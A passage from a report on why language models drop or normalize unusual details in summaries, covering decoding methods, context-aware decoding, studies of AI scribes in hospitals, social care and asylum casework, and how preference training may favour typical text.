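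Newer models did much better. Scores for OpenAI's models after 20 edits rose from 14.7% for a November 2024 version of GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, from March 2026. Stronger models have come out since, so the 25% estimate is probably too high for the best current ones.

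## How the choice of decoding method affects unlikely content

Mohamed and colleagues reduced the distortion in their translation chains partly by adjusting the temperature, a decoding setting. Changing the decoding method doesn't require retraining the model, so it is a fairly easy way to try to keep unusual details. Whether it works depends on how close the model came to writing the right words.

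### Choosing between "daily" and "on Mondays"

Take the first section's example again, in which a model has written "She takes methotrexate 15 mg". Suppose it now gives "on Mondays" a probability of 0.30 and "daily" 0.60. Ten irrelevant words have 0.01 each. For simplicity, "on Mondays" counts as one piece here. The common decoding methods work as follows:

- *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable piece.
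- *Plain sampling* draws a piece at random in proportion to the probabilities.
- *Temperature* sampling first raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature below 1 favours the leading pieces, and one above 1 evens out the probabilities.
- *Top-p sampling* keeps the smallest set of leading pieces whose probabilities add up to more than $p$, and draws from that set.
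- *Min-p sampling* drops every piece whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the leader's.

| Method | "on Mondays" | "daily" | Irrelevant word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 20% | 80% | Under 1% |
| Plain sampling (temperature 1) | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Temperature 2 | 24% | 33% | 43% |
| Top-p, $p$ = 0.8 | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| Top-p, $p$ = 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
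| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | 33% | 67% | 0% |

None of these decoding methods changes how words rank by probability, so "on Mondays" never becomes more likely than "daily". Raising the temperature to 2 mainly makes irrelevant words more likely.

Greedy decoding keeps the source's word whenever that word is the most probable. If "on Mondays" had a probability of 0.85, greedy decoding would always keep it, while plain sampling would lose it 15% of the time. Suppose a model gives the correct word a probability of 0.85 for every ordinary detail and 0.30 for every unusual one, and that some other word is more probable in each unusual case. Plain sampling loses 15% of the ordinary details and 70% of the unusual ones, a selective loss of 55 percentage points. Greedy decoding loses none of the ordinary details and all of the unusual ones, a selective loss of 100 points. A decoding method can therefore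 make a summary more accurate overall while losing more of its unusual content.

*Beam search* keeps several partial outputs and compares the probabilities of longer stretches of text. Suppose "daily" has a probability of 0.60 and "on Mondays" has 0.30. The sentence could go on in many ways after "daily", so the most likely continuation has a probability of only 0.4. "On Mondays" almost always ends the sentence, with a probability of 0.9. The totals are 0.60 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27, so beam search picks "on Mondays". If the continuations were equally predictable, it would pick "daily".

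*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) cites earlier research in which beam search tended to give more factual output than greedy decoding or random sampling. But beam search does badly at open-ended writing, and according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), developers of conversational systems have largely abandoned it.

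### How much temperature matters in practice

The largest reported effect comes from Peters and Chin-Yee, who studied whether summaries drop the limits on scientific claims. The odds that a summary contained a generalized claim were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. If half the summaries had such a claim at 0.7, about 19% would have one at 0. Only 400 of the 4,300 summaries of abstracts were generated at temperature 0. Based on the standard error, the true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from about 50% to 88%.

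Other studies found much smaller effects. Liu and colleagues repeated their comparison of human and model summaries at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 0.7 and with a less detailed prompt. Across these settings, the human summaries won 70% to 75% of the comparisons on informativeness and 68% to 74% on faithfulness. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes and colleagues tried 20 temperatures between 0 and 1 on the clinical trial abstracts. They measured how consistently the claims in a short summary reappeared in longer ones. For models that could follow length instructions, this consistency fell by only 1% to 9% as the temperature rose.

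*Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models' scores for faithfulness to a supplied text changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 between temperatures 0 and 1. The exception was Falcon-7B, an old and weak model, whose score fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one measure. These scores are based on similarity, so they could miss a changed dose.

Peters and Chin-Yee may have found a larger effect because they counted a summary as generalized if even one claim was too broad. A single random choice that broadened a claim could change how they classified the summary, but it would barely change an average score.

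Temperature also seems to have little effect on how well a model recalls rare facts from memory. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested four recent open models on 1,094 questions about obscure knowledge. The share of complete answers differed by less than half a percentage point between temperatures 0 and 1. But this is weak evidence about summaries, because a summarizer has the fact in its input.

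Higher temperatures reduce accuracy much more in some models than in others. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) tested 13 models on exam questions. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy, while the other seven lost at most 10. On these more robust models, methods that drop unlikely words, such as top-p and min-p, were no better than plain temperature sampling at 0.7 or 1.0.

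For summaries of important documents, a low temperature is probably safer. But none of these studies separated unusual details from ordinary ones, so they can't rule out the problem with greedy decoding in the example above.

### Style changes at every temperature

*Voice Under Revision* tests whether decoding causes stylistic normalization. The researcher had the three models rewrite 50 of the personal stories at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.0, and calculated the effect size for each of the 13 features at each temperature. Effect sizes at different temperatures correlated above 0.96 for every model, so the features that changed most at one temperature also changed most at the others.

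The correlation between the effects at temperatures 0 and 1 doesn't show whether temperature changes their size, because it would be perfect even if every effect were twice as large at 0 as at 1. But at temperature 1 the models sample from their own unadjusted probabilities, and the same pattern appeared there. The tendency toward longer words and fewer contractions must therefore already be in those probabilities, perhaps partly because of preference training, so decoding is probably not the main cause.

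### Comparing the probabilities with and without the source

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced *context-aware decoding* (CAD), which can change the order of the words. It runs the same model twice at each step, once with the source and once without it, and favours words that the source makes more likely:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{p(y \mid \text{with source})^{1+\alpha}}{p(y \mid \text{without source})^{\alpha}}.$$

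The decoder rescales these scores into probabilities and then picks a word by any of the usual methods. When $\alpha$ is 0, this is ordinary decoding. Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries and 1 for tests in which the source contradicts what the model has learned.

Suppose that, without the letter, the model gives "on Mondays" a probability of 0.001 and "daily" 0.50. With $\alpha$ = 1, the scores are

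$$\frac{0.30^2}{0.001} = 90 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{0.60^2}{0.50} = 0.72,$$

so the unusual words win easily. In this example, any $\alpha$ above about 0.13 is enough.

The same calculation can also favor words that make no sense. The letter mentions a fridge, so "fridge" might have a probability of 0.001 with the letter and 0.00000001 without it. It is a terrible continuation in both cases, but its score is 100, and greedy decoding would produce "She takes methotrexate 15 mg fridge". Dropping unlikely words before the comparison would prevent this, but using top-p or min-p afterward wouldn't, because "fridge" would already have the highest score.

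CAD can also damage ordinary details. Suppose the next word should be "well", in "She is sleeping well", and the model gives it a probability of 0.90 with the letter and 0.80 without. Its CAD score is about 1.0. A wrong word whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.05 scores 2.5 and is chosen instead. The right word scores lower because it was already likely without the letter, so the letter could add little to its probability. If this happened often, CAD would be biased against ordinary details instead of unusual ones.

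### Adjusting the strength word by word

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, replace the fixed $\alpha$ with one that the decoder recalculates for each word. It equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities with and without the source, a measure that is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. If the source barely changes the model's predictions, the decoder barely adjusts them. In the methotrexate example the divergence would be roughly 0.25:

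| Next word or words | With the letter | Without the letter | Score, $\alpha$ = 1 | Score, $\alpha$ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "on Mondays" | 0.30 | 0.001 | 90 | 1.25 |
| "daily" | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| "fridge" | 0.001 | 0.00000001 | 100 | 0.02 |

"On Mondays" is still the top choice, and "fridge" is no longer likely to be chosen. For summaries, AdaCAD keeps $\alpha$ at 0.3 or higher because the divergence tends to be low at the start of a long output. The researchers think this may be because models often begin with generic text.

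*Pointwise mutual information*, a close relative of CAD, compares the logarithms of the two probabilities, which ranks words by the ratio of the probabilities. That ratio is 300 for "on Mondays", 1.2 for "daily" and 100,000 for "fridge", so noise is an even bigger problem.

van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, limit the problem by adding a penalty for generally common words only when the model is uncertain. They suspected that uncertain models fall back on text that was frequent in training. In both models they studied, uncertainty, measured by entropy, was higher at the start of unsupported passages than at supported words.

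One news story was about a driver who had killed a man after drinking beer. BART's summary called the jailed driver "a man" with ordinary beam search and "a drink-driver" with the new method, which kept the kind of specific detail that normalization removes. But with the same method, a second model's summary stated that the crash had killed a couple instead of one man. Overall, one measure of factual accuracy rose slightly for both models and another fell.

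The method also wouldn't correct "daily". The penalty only applied when entropy was above about 3.6. Entropy in this example is about 1.1, which is fairly low because the model puts most of its probability on two words, one right and one wrong, rather than spreading it over hundreds.

In *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024) suggest that a source's topic leads the model to write what is probable for that topic and neglect the source's details. Their decoding method therefore compares each word's probability given the source with its probability given the topic alone, and it improved faithfulness on the XSum dataset. In a summary of a letter about arthritis, this should penalize stock phrases about joint pain more than a comparison with language in general would.

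### Results when the source contradicts the model

CAD helps most clearly on questions about altered passages. In the NQ-Swap test, researchers replace the answer in a passage with another name or date, and the model has to give the new one. Shi and colleagues found that CAD raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy from 9.6% to 37.7%. The instruction-following FLAN-T5 11B improved only from 73.0% to 77.1%.

Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, tested six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on passages that contradicted common knowledge and passages that agreed with it. The table shows their average scores out of 100:

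| Decoding method | Contradicting passages | Agreeing passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Lower temperature | 60.5 | 74.9 |
| CAD | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 67.4 | 75.5 |

Context-aware decoding (CAD) raised scores by 7.8 points when the passage was surprising and lowered them by 2.1 points when it wasn't. For example, one unsurprising passage gave 1960 and 1980 as years when the United States won Olympic gold in ice hockey. Llama-3.1-8B answered "1960" with normal decoding but "not provided" with CAD. AdaCAD, an adaptive version of CAD, avoided the loss but kept less than half of the gain.

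Lee and colleagues' own method compares the full prompt with two altered versions, one that tells the model to ignore the passage and one that contains an unrelated passage. The decoder gives more weight to the comparison with the "ignore" version, because telling the model to ignore the passage has little effect when the passage agrees with the model's knowledge. This method kept most of CAD's gain without the loss, but took about three times as long as ordinary sampling.

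CAD also sharpens the probabilities by raising them to the power $1 + \alpha$, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature to $1/(1+\alpha)$, or 0.5 when $\alpha$ is 1. In the lower-temperature row, sharpening alone produced almost no gain, so CAD's gains in this test must come from the comparison with the altered prompt.

A common objection to context-aware decoding (CAD) is that it makes models repeat a document's errors. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* describes a method that decides at each step whether to favor the source or what the model learned in training. When the source was wrong and the model could answer correctly without it, the share of correct answers rose from below 6% to between 16% and 33%. This helps with question answering, but the objection applies less to summaries, which should usually report what the source says.

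### Results on summaries

Shi and colleagues also reported large gains from CAD on news summaries. On one collection, CAD raised LLaMA-30B's score on an automatic measure of factual accuracy from 76.8 to 87.8. However, they compared CAD with top-p sampling, which is more random than greedy decoding. When the AdaCAD researchers compared CAD with greedy decoding on the newer Llama-3-70B, CAD scored slightly lower on both news collections (91.0 against 91.4, and 84.3 against 85.3). Some of the original gain may therefore have come from reducing randomness.

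CAD and AdaCAD did much better on summaries of meetings. The user asked for a summary of one topic, either central or marginal to the meeting. AdaCAD raised the faithfulness score from 81.6 to 88.1 on central topics and from 61.2 to 75.8 on marginal ones. For a marginal item about a budget report, CAD continued the transcript with invented speakers, while AdaCAD wrote one accurate sentence. These results suggest that ordinary decoding is least reliable on content the source covers only briefly. But the user had named the topic, so the test doesn't show whether a model would include it without being asked.

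Two other methods don't need a comparison with the model's prior. One, *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), raises the probability of every word that occurs in the source. The letter contains "Mondays" but not "daily", so slightly more than doubling the odds of "on Mondays" would be enough to make it more likely than "daily". The method could also help a model keep "nesh", although nobody has tested it on dialect. With Llama-3-8B, it scored 66 for factual accuracy on one set of news summaries, compared with 46 for CAD. It was less accurate than CAD on NQ-Swap, where the source contradicts the model's prior.

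*PrefixNLI* (2025) describes a small second model that checks, before each word, whether the source supports the summary so far. If the checker gives "daily" a 20% chance of being supported, the decoder could multiply the word's probability by 0.2/0.8, lowering it from 0.60 to 0.15. "On Mondays", at 0.30, then becomes the most likely choice. On one news collection, this method raised the share of supported sentences from 66.7% to 74.8% for a model with 1 billion parameters, compared with 70.1% for CAD. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the share rose from 81.5% to 87.0%.

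This method may still favour vagueness. "Regularly" is true of someone who takes a drug every Monday, so the checker wouldn't penalize it. A summary that ended the sentence at "15 mg" would also pass.

### When the model never gets to the detail

Decoding can restore "on Mondays" because the model has already started a sentence about methotrexate and ranks the right words second. It may not restore the burning hands, because a summary can omit them without containing a wrong word, so there may be no close choice between words for the decoder to correct.

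CAD favours words that would be surprising without the letter, so it can work against a surprising detail that begins with an ordinary word. Suppose the model is about to start a new sentence, and gives a probability of 0.50 to the first word of a sentence about methotrexate and 0.02 to the first word of one about the patient's hands. If both words are equally likely without the letter, CAD's denominator makes no difference, and with $\alpha$ = 1 its numerator turns a disadvantage of 25 to 1 into 625 to 1.

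Two earlier findings suggest that many omissions are of this kind. Zhou and colleagues used a model's internal activity before it started writing to partly predict which words its summary would keep. Trienes and colleagues found that repeated summaries mostly contained the same claims, although the summaries were generated at a fairly low temperature of 0.3.

Researchers could distinguish the two kinds of failure by recording a model's word probabilities while it summarizes letters with planted unusual details. If the model writes "daily" but ranked the letter's wording, "on Mondays", second, a better decoding method might help. If it never starts a sentence about an unusual symptom in the hands, asking directly for unusual symptoms would probably help more.

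### What users of hosted models can change

Most people use models through a company's website or programming interface. CAD and related methods need the probabilities of all the candidate words at every step, and control over which one comes next. The AdaCAD paper notes that hosted models such as GPT-4 often don't provide this. Many chat websites don't even let users set the temperature, as Peters and Chin-Yee point out.

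Changing the prompt can also help. Lee and colleagues told their models to follow the passage even if it contradicted what they had learned in training. With ordinary sampling, this raised the average score on NQ-Swap from 56.9 to 60.3, a bit less than half the gain from their decoding method.

Another option is to generate several summaries. If each has an independent 30% chance of including "on Mondays", at least one of five will include it 83% of the time. The most common version would usually have "daily" instead, so someone has to check the differences against the letter. In *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, Wang and colleagues automate this step by scoring each sentence for support in the source. But if each summary has only a 2% chance of mentioning the burning hands, all five will omit them about 90% of the time, and selection can't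 recover them.

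## Reports from hospitals, public services and other working settings

Doctors, social workers and asylum officials already use summaries written by language models. Evaluations of these tools count errors, and some also measure the time saved or compare the tools with human note-takers. They rarely record whether a lost detail was unusual, so they are only indirect evidence of whether models drop unusual details more often than ordinary ones. They are better evidence of how much detail is lost in practice and whether anyone notices.

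### Clinical notes

An AI scribe records and transcribes a conversation between a doctor and a patient, then drafts a note for the doctor to correct. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a large evaluation by Asgari and colleagues of model-written notes, in which clinicians labelled 12,999 sentences from 18 experimental set-ups. About 190 sentences (1.47%) were unsupported, and 44% of these could have affected the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The omission rate was higher, at 3.45%.

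A scribe can have a low overall omission rate and still omit unusual details far more often than other details. Suppose 2% of what patients say is unusual, and a scribe omits 20% of that but only 3.1% of everything else. Its overall omission rate would be about 3.4%.

Rates of unsupported content also vary between studies, from 1.47% to 61.6% according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting research on medical summaries. The checklist also cites Bednarczyk and colleagues, who reviewed 30 studies and found that only one had analysed the risks to patients' safety.

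*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a practical way to collect data on errors in AI-written notes. Thirty-one physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024 and evaluated 356 of those notes. They looked for accidental omissions, accidental inclusions, invented content and bias, and rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it.

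The same form could measure whether notes omit unusual details more often than ordinary ones. Physicians would have to mark whether each omitted detail was unusual for that kind of visit, and do the same for a sample of the details that the note kept. But a physician who has forgotten that the patient's hands burned won't notice that the note leaves it out, so reviewers should check the note against a recording.

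Some scribes also make details vaguer. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compares six products for primary care. All six omitted something at least once, and the evaluators marked three for "generalizations". They found no errors in names or numbers, which is reassuring for details like a dose. But the results only show how many products made each type of error, not how often each product made it.

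### What human note-takers leave out

An AI scribe that omits an odd symptom is worse than a doctor only if the doctor would have written the symptom down. Two studies that scored notes by both give different answers. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* covers an outpatient trial with 18 pairs of notes, each pair from the same appointment. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, a 2024 study, compares notes for the colleagues who take over a patient's care. The scores are out of 5:

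| Setting | Quality scored | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient appointments | Thoroughness | 4.56 | 3.94 |
| Outpatient appointments | Accuracy | 4.67 | 4.83 |
| Emergency handoffs | Completeness | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Emergency handoffs | Correctness | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Emergency handoffs | Patient safety | 4.06 | 4.50 |

In the outpatient trial, a thorough note was one that had no omissions and covered everything important to the patient, so the scribe's advantage in thoroughness is encouraging. A scribe has the whole conversation available, while a busy doctor may write the note from memory. If the patient mentions her burning hands once while the doctor is examining her knees, the scribe could well be more likely to record it. But 18 pairs is a very small sample, and the scores don't show which details were missing.

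The AI emergency notes received a completeness score of only 2 in 12 of 150 ratings, compared with 3 of 150 for the physicians' notes. Serious omissions could therefore be several times as common in the AI notes, even though the average scores differ by just 0.16.

Other comparisons are also mixed. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, physicians' notes scored modestly higher overall than an AI scribe's. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reviews a study by Morey and colleagues that compared an AI scribe with human scribes across 710 emergency visits. The AI's notes were similar in quality to the human scribes' for adults but worse for children. Physicians also spent more time on notes with the AI than with a human scribe.

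The result for children might mean that the scribe does worse on less typical visits, but visits with children also differ in other ways. For example, a parent often does much of the talking, which could make it harder for the software to attribute symptoms to the right person.

Human notes are a low standard in some settings. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* describes omissions as particularly common in existing intensive-care documentation, so a model could match those notes and still leave out a lot of detail.

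### Rare words and uncommon speech

An AI scribe can lose a detail when it turns speech into text, before it starts on the summary. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account from a clinic that used a scribe in Dutch, gives two examples. The scribe wrote "pantoprazole", a stomach drug, as "plantenzorg" (plant care). It also turned "nebivolol", a heart drug, into a statement that the patient "reports no fun".

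Both errors replaced a rare word with everyday ones, as in the transcription experiments described earlier. But these drug names are routine in a cardiology clinic, so the software seems to have favored words that are common in general speech. A doctor would spot "plant care" immediately, but "reports no fun" is more dangerous because it could pass for a symptom of depression.

The clinicians presumably chose these examples because they were striking, and don't report how many drug names the scribe got right.

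Notes about patients with uncommon speech may lose ordinary details as well as unusual ones. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* warns that speech-recognition errors may make notes less accurate for underrepresented groups of speakers. One possible remedy is to train the speech recognizer further on recordings of regional speech. *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025) tests this for British public services and reports better performance on the dialects in the study.

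Comparing unusual and ordinary details from the same patient would miss much of this problem, because the software might mistranscribe both equally often. Researchers would need to have people with different accents read the same script, and then compare the resulting notes.

### Social workers' records

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, interviewed 39 people, most of them social workers, about AI transcription in social care. The study covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation that commented on the research. Oliver Bruff, an institute researcher, presented the findings in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a CELCIS webinar on children's services.

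One draft record said that a person had symptoms of suicidal ideation, although nobody had mentioned this in the conversation. The social worker noticed and removed it. Other records contained the wrong names. Another type of error was including less important details, such as the weather or someone's pets, when the record should have focused on parents' intense arguments, which were distressing their child.

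The last example looks more like poor judgment about what the record is for than selective loss of unusual details. Arguments between parents are a common subject in social work, and the pets may well have been the less expected detail.

Normalization shows most clearly in the language the tools use. Bruff said they reproduce the wording of their training text, which can be dehumanizing and can differ from the person-centred language social workers expect. One social worker called the way her tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

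Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, was more positive in the same webinar. He said records had become more detailed and accurate, and staff in the pilot saved up to nine hours a week on average. His managers also check that each record is personal to the child and doesn't look as though AI wrote it. This suggests they see generic records as a risk, but Morgan gave no figures on how often they find one.

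Interviews can't establish how common these errors are. People remember an invented suicide risk more easily than a missing sentence. None of the social workers said that errors had remained in their own finished records, although some had seen possible errors in colleagues' work. Bruff noted that local authorities mostly evaluate the tools for efficiency, so the quality of the records gets less attention.

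Checking also varies widely. Some social workers read through a draft in two minutes, while others checked it line by line and saved no time. A quick read should catch a wrong name more reliably than an omission, because nothing in the draft shows what is missing. In *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”*, Hilborne (2026) reports concerns that the tools are affecting the integrity of documents in family justice, where a judge who wasn't at the original conversation may rely on the record.

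*AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care*, from the London School of Economics, describes research led by Sam Rickman on model-written summaries of case notes. The summaries used words like "disabled", "unable" or "complex" significantly more for men than for women. The summaries were more likely to omit women's needs, or describe them in milder terms, than similar needs in men.

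This is closer to a test of selective loss than the interviews are, because it compares needs of similar seriousness. But women's care needs aren't unusual, so the finding shows a bias related to gender, not rarity. It still shows that a model can lose important content unevenly, which nobody would notice from a single summary.

### Asylum interviews

An asylum decision often depends on one person's account, and the detail that matters may be one that few other claimants mention. Suppose a claimant says the police are looking for him because he repaired a radio for an opposition group. A plausible summary, such as "he fears persecution for his political opinions", omits the repair and may give the wrong reason, since he might have no political opinions.

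The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which a language model summarized interview transcripts, some more than 50 pages long. Technical specialists checked every summary before anyone used it, and removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information.

Officials with the remaining summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average than a comparison group, which implies a reduction from about 72 minutes to 49. Reviewers upheld a similar share of the decisions they sampled from each group. In a survey of 26 users, 77% said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% said the summaries contained the right amount of information.

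The result for decision quality applies only to summaries that had already passed a specialist's check, so it doesn't show what would have happened with the other 9%. The evaluation also groups inaccuracies with omissions, and doesn't record whether the missing facts were unusual or how often officials miss the same facts when they read a transcript without a summary.

All asylum caseworkers got the tool in April 2026. By then specialists were checking only a small sample, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by Open Rights Group, a campaign group that wants the Home Office to stop using the tool. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July, and 22% failed. They rechecked 56 summaries, and 30 failed again, which is 15% of the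 original sample.

The campaigners compare these rates with the pilot's 9%, but the standards seem to have been different. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) uses the department's replies to information requests to describe the marking form. A summary fails if it isn't useful for getting to know the case or if it scores 2 or below for factual consistency. The form also has a score for relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone can't make a summary fail.

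A summary that left out the radio could therefore pass, as long as it was consistent and helped the official get started. The specialists already record relevance, so publishing those scores would at least show how often important facts are left out. Finding out whether unusual facts are more likely to be left out would take a much larger sample. If one claim in 20 depended on a very unusual fact, the 203 summaries would include only about ten such claims.

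Complaints from users would be a much worse guide. Caseworkers can report a bad summary by email, but Illingworth found that they had sent only seven reports in four months. The Open Rights Group estimates that the department processed about 70,000 cases in that time, or about one report per 10,000 cases. By comparison, 15% of the sampled summaries failed twice. Many failures may have been too minor to report, but the gap is far too large for a lack of complaints to be reassuring.

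The main safeguard is the transcript. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the responsible minister said that officials must read all the evidence in a case. Officials who read the transcript carefully can recover anything the summary lost. But the 23 minutes saved came from time spent reviewing transcripts. The summary might help officials read faster without missing anything, or it might encourage them to skim, which makes it easy to miss unusual details the summary left out.

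Claimants can't correct the summary either, because, as Illingworth points out, they never see it.

The tool runs on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that did far worse than newer ones in the long editing tests described earlier. A better model would probably make fewer errors, but this case shows that studies of old models can still be relevant to important decisions. Some newer uses have no published error rate. Illingworth's *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (2026) describes AI summaries of about 1,200 referrals a month to the British service that bars people from working with children.

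### One woman missing from three summaries

The Digital Orientalist's *Loss by Omission* (2026) describes a small test in which Edward Ross asked ChatGPT 5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Microsoft's M365 Copilot to summarize the first book of the *Milindapañha*, a Buddhist text about a Greek king who debates with a monk. All three left out an unnamed female follower, the only woman in the whole work who takes an active part in the story.

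This could easily happen without selective loss. She isn't a central character, and if each summary left out 80% of the minor characters at random, all three would omit her about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). Ross also seems to have singled her out after reading the summaries, and doesn't report how many comparable male characters were left out. It would be fairer to choose the characters in advance and have people write summaries of the same length for comparison.

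Two other changes look more like normalization. Claude described the Abhidhamma, a body of technical commentary on Buddhist doctrine, as "Buddhist philosophy". ChatGPT left out that the king and the monk were connected in a past life. Such connections are common in Buddhist texts, though perhaps not in the text that ChatGPT was trained on.

Ross then gave Copilot its own summary and the original text, and asked it to list everything important the summary had omitted. Copilot correctly reported that almost all of the story was missing, but it didn't mention the woman. Asking a model to check its own summary may therefore recover the main events and still miss a minor detail, because the model can judge that detail unimportant both times.

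## Training models to keep what is unusual in a user's text

Asking a model to keep the writer's voice only partly works, and most users can't control how a hosted model selects words. Developers can change the model itself, but they first need to know which part of training makes it more likely to drop unusual content. One plausible cause is preference training, which relies on ratings of the model's outputs.

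### How raters could teach a model to prefer the usual

People find familiar text easier to read, and may rate it higher for that reason. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this *typicality bias*. Leaving out a noise term, their model of the score that raters give an output $y$ is

$$\text{score}(y) = q(y) + \alpha \log p_0(y).$$

Here $q(y)$ is how good the output really is, $p_0(y)$ is the probability that the base model gave it before this training, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Preference training raises the expected score, minus a penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away from the base model. The model that does best under these terms gives each output a probability proportional to

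$$p_0(y)^{\gamma} \, e^{q(y)/\beta},$$

where the power $\gamma$ equals $1 + \alpha/\beta$. Any bias towards familiar text makes this power greater than 1. If two outputs are equally good, the more probable one then gains at the other's expense. With a power of 2, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01, or about 0.99 and 0.01 after rescaling.

Ties like this are probably common in rewriting. A rater who sees "nesh" in one version of the patient's letter and "sensitive to the cold" in another may think both are fine, and so choose the more usual phrase. Facts should be safer if raters check the source. Suppose the source says "on Mondays", but the base model gives "daily" a probability of 0.9 and "on Mondays" 0.1. Raters mark "daily" down enough to multiply the odds of "on Mondays" by 150. Without typicality bias, the trained model would write "on Mondays" 94% of the time. If the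 bias squared the base model's odds, it would do so only 65% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in 6,874 pairs of answers from a collection of human ratings. Both answers in a pair had the same rating for correctness, but raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities.

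These estimates don't show that the power is near 2, because they use the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole output. For an output of 100 tokens, 0.57 corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 0.0057. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the power is about 1.06, which changes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.91 and 0.09.

There is even less evidence on summaries. Zhang and colleagues also examined four other preference datasets, one of which contains people's choices between summaries. Across these datasets, raters preferred the more probable output 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. Most of the datasets lack separate ratings for correctness, so raters may have chosen the more probable summaries because they were more accurate. The paper's experiments on model outputs cover poems, stories, jokes, dialogue, question answering and made-up training data,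 so they don't test whether typicality bias makes a model drop or change details in a user's text.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, may cause more of the narrowing than preference training does. In a test with poems, the variety score of a 70-billion-parameter model fell from 45.4% to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, and then to 10.8% after preference training.

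*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces the same stages in the open Olmo 3 models on 15 tasks, including three sets of summaries. The version trained to reason at length lost 62% of the base model's variety during fine-tuning and 4% during preference training. The version trained to answer directly lost 38% in the first stage and 23% in the second. The researchers attribute the difference largely to the training data. In the direct version, preference training reduced variety most in summaries and in reasoning about code.

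That is the closest evidence that preference training makes summaries more uniform. But the study measures how much 16 summaries of one source differ from one another, which doesn't show whether they keep unusual details. All 16 could be nearly identical and still mention the burning hands. Narrowing is also not inevitable, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models produce outputs more varied than the text they should match.

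Developers also use language models as raters, and these could have their own typicality bias. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of small models through training, testing them as both writers and judges of short stories. The trained models wrote stories that were 7% to 25% less surprising per token to a model from the other family. But when they judged which of two stories was better, their preference for the more predictable one grew by an estimated less than 1 percentage point, although the data can't rule out growth of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

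### Training on sources that contradict the model

Preference training can also teach a model to follow the source. A developer could give it two summaries of the patient's letter, and mark the one with "on Mondays" as preferred and the one with "daily" as rejected. *Context-DPO* (2024) trains models to follow a supplied text in this way, using a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). It minimizes

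$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(a) - g(b)]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}.$$

Here $a$ is the preferred output, $b$ is the rejected one, $p(y)$ is the current probability of an output $y$, and $p_0(y)$ is its probability before this training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Making "on Mondays" more likely than it was therefore improves the result, even if it was very unlikely to begin with.

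Sources with altered facts are useful for this training. A model trained on text that describes methotrexate as a weekly drug could get the patient's schedule roughly right without following her letter closely. If the developer changes the letter to contradict that text, the model can produce the preferred summary only by following the letter closely.

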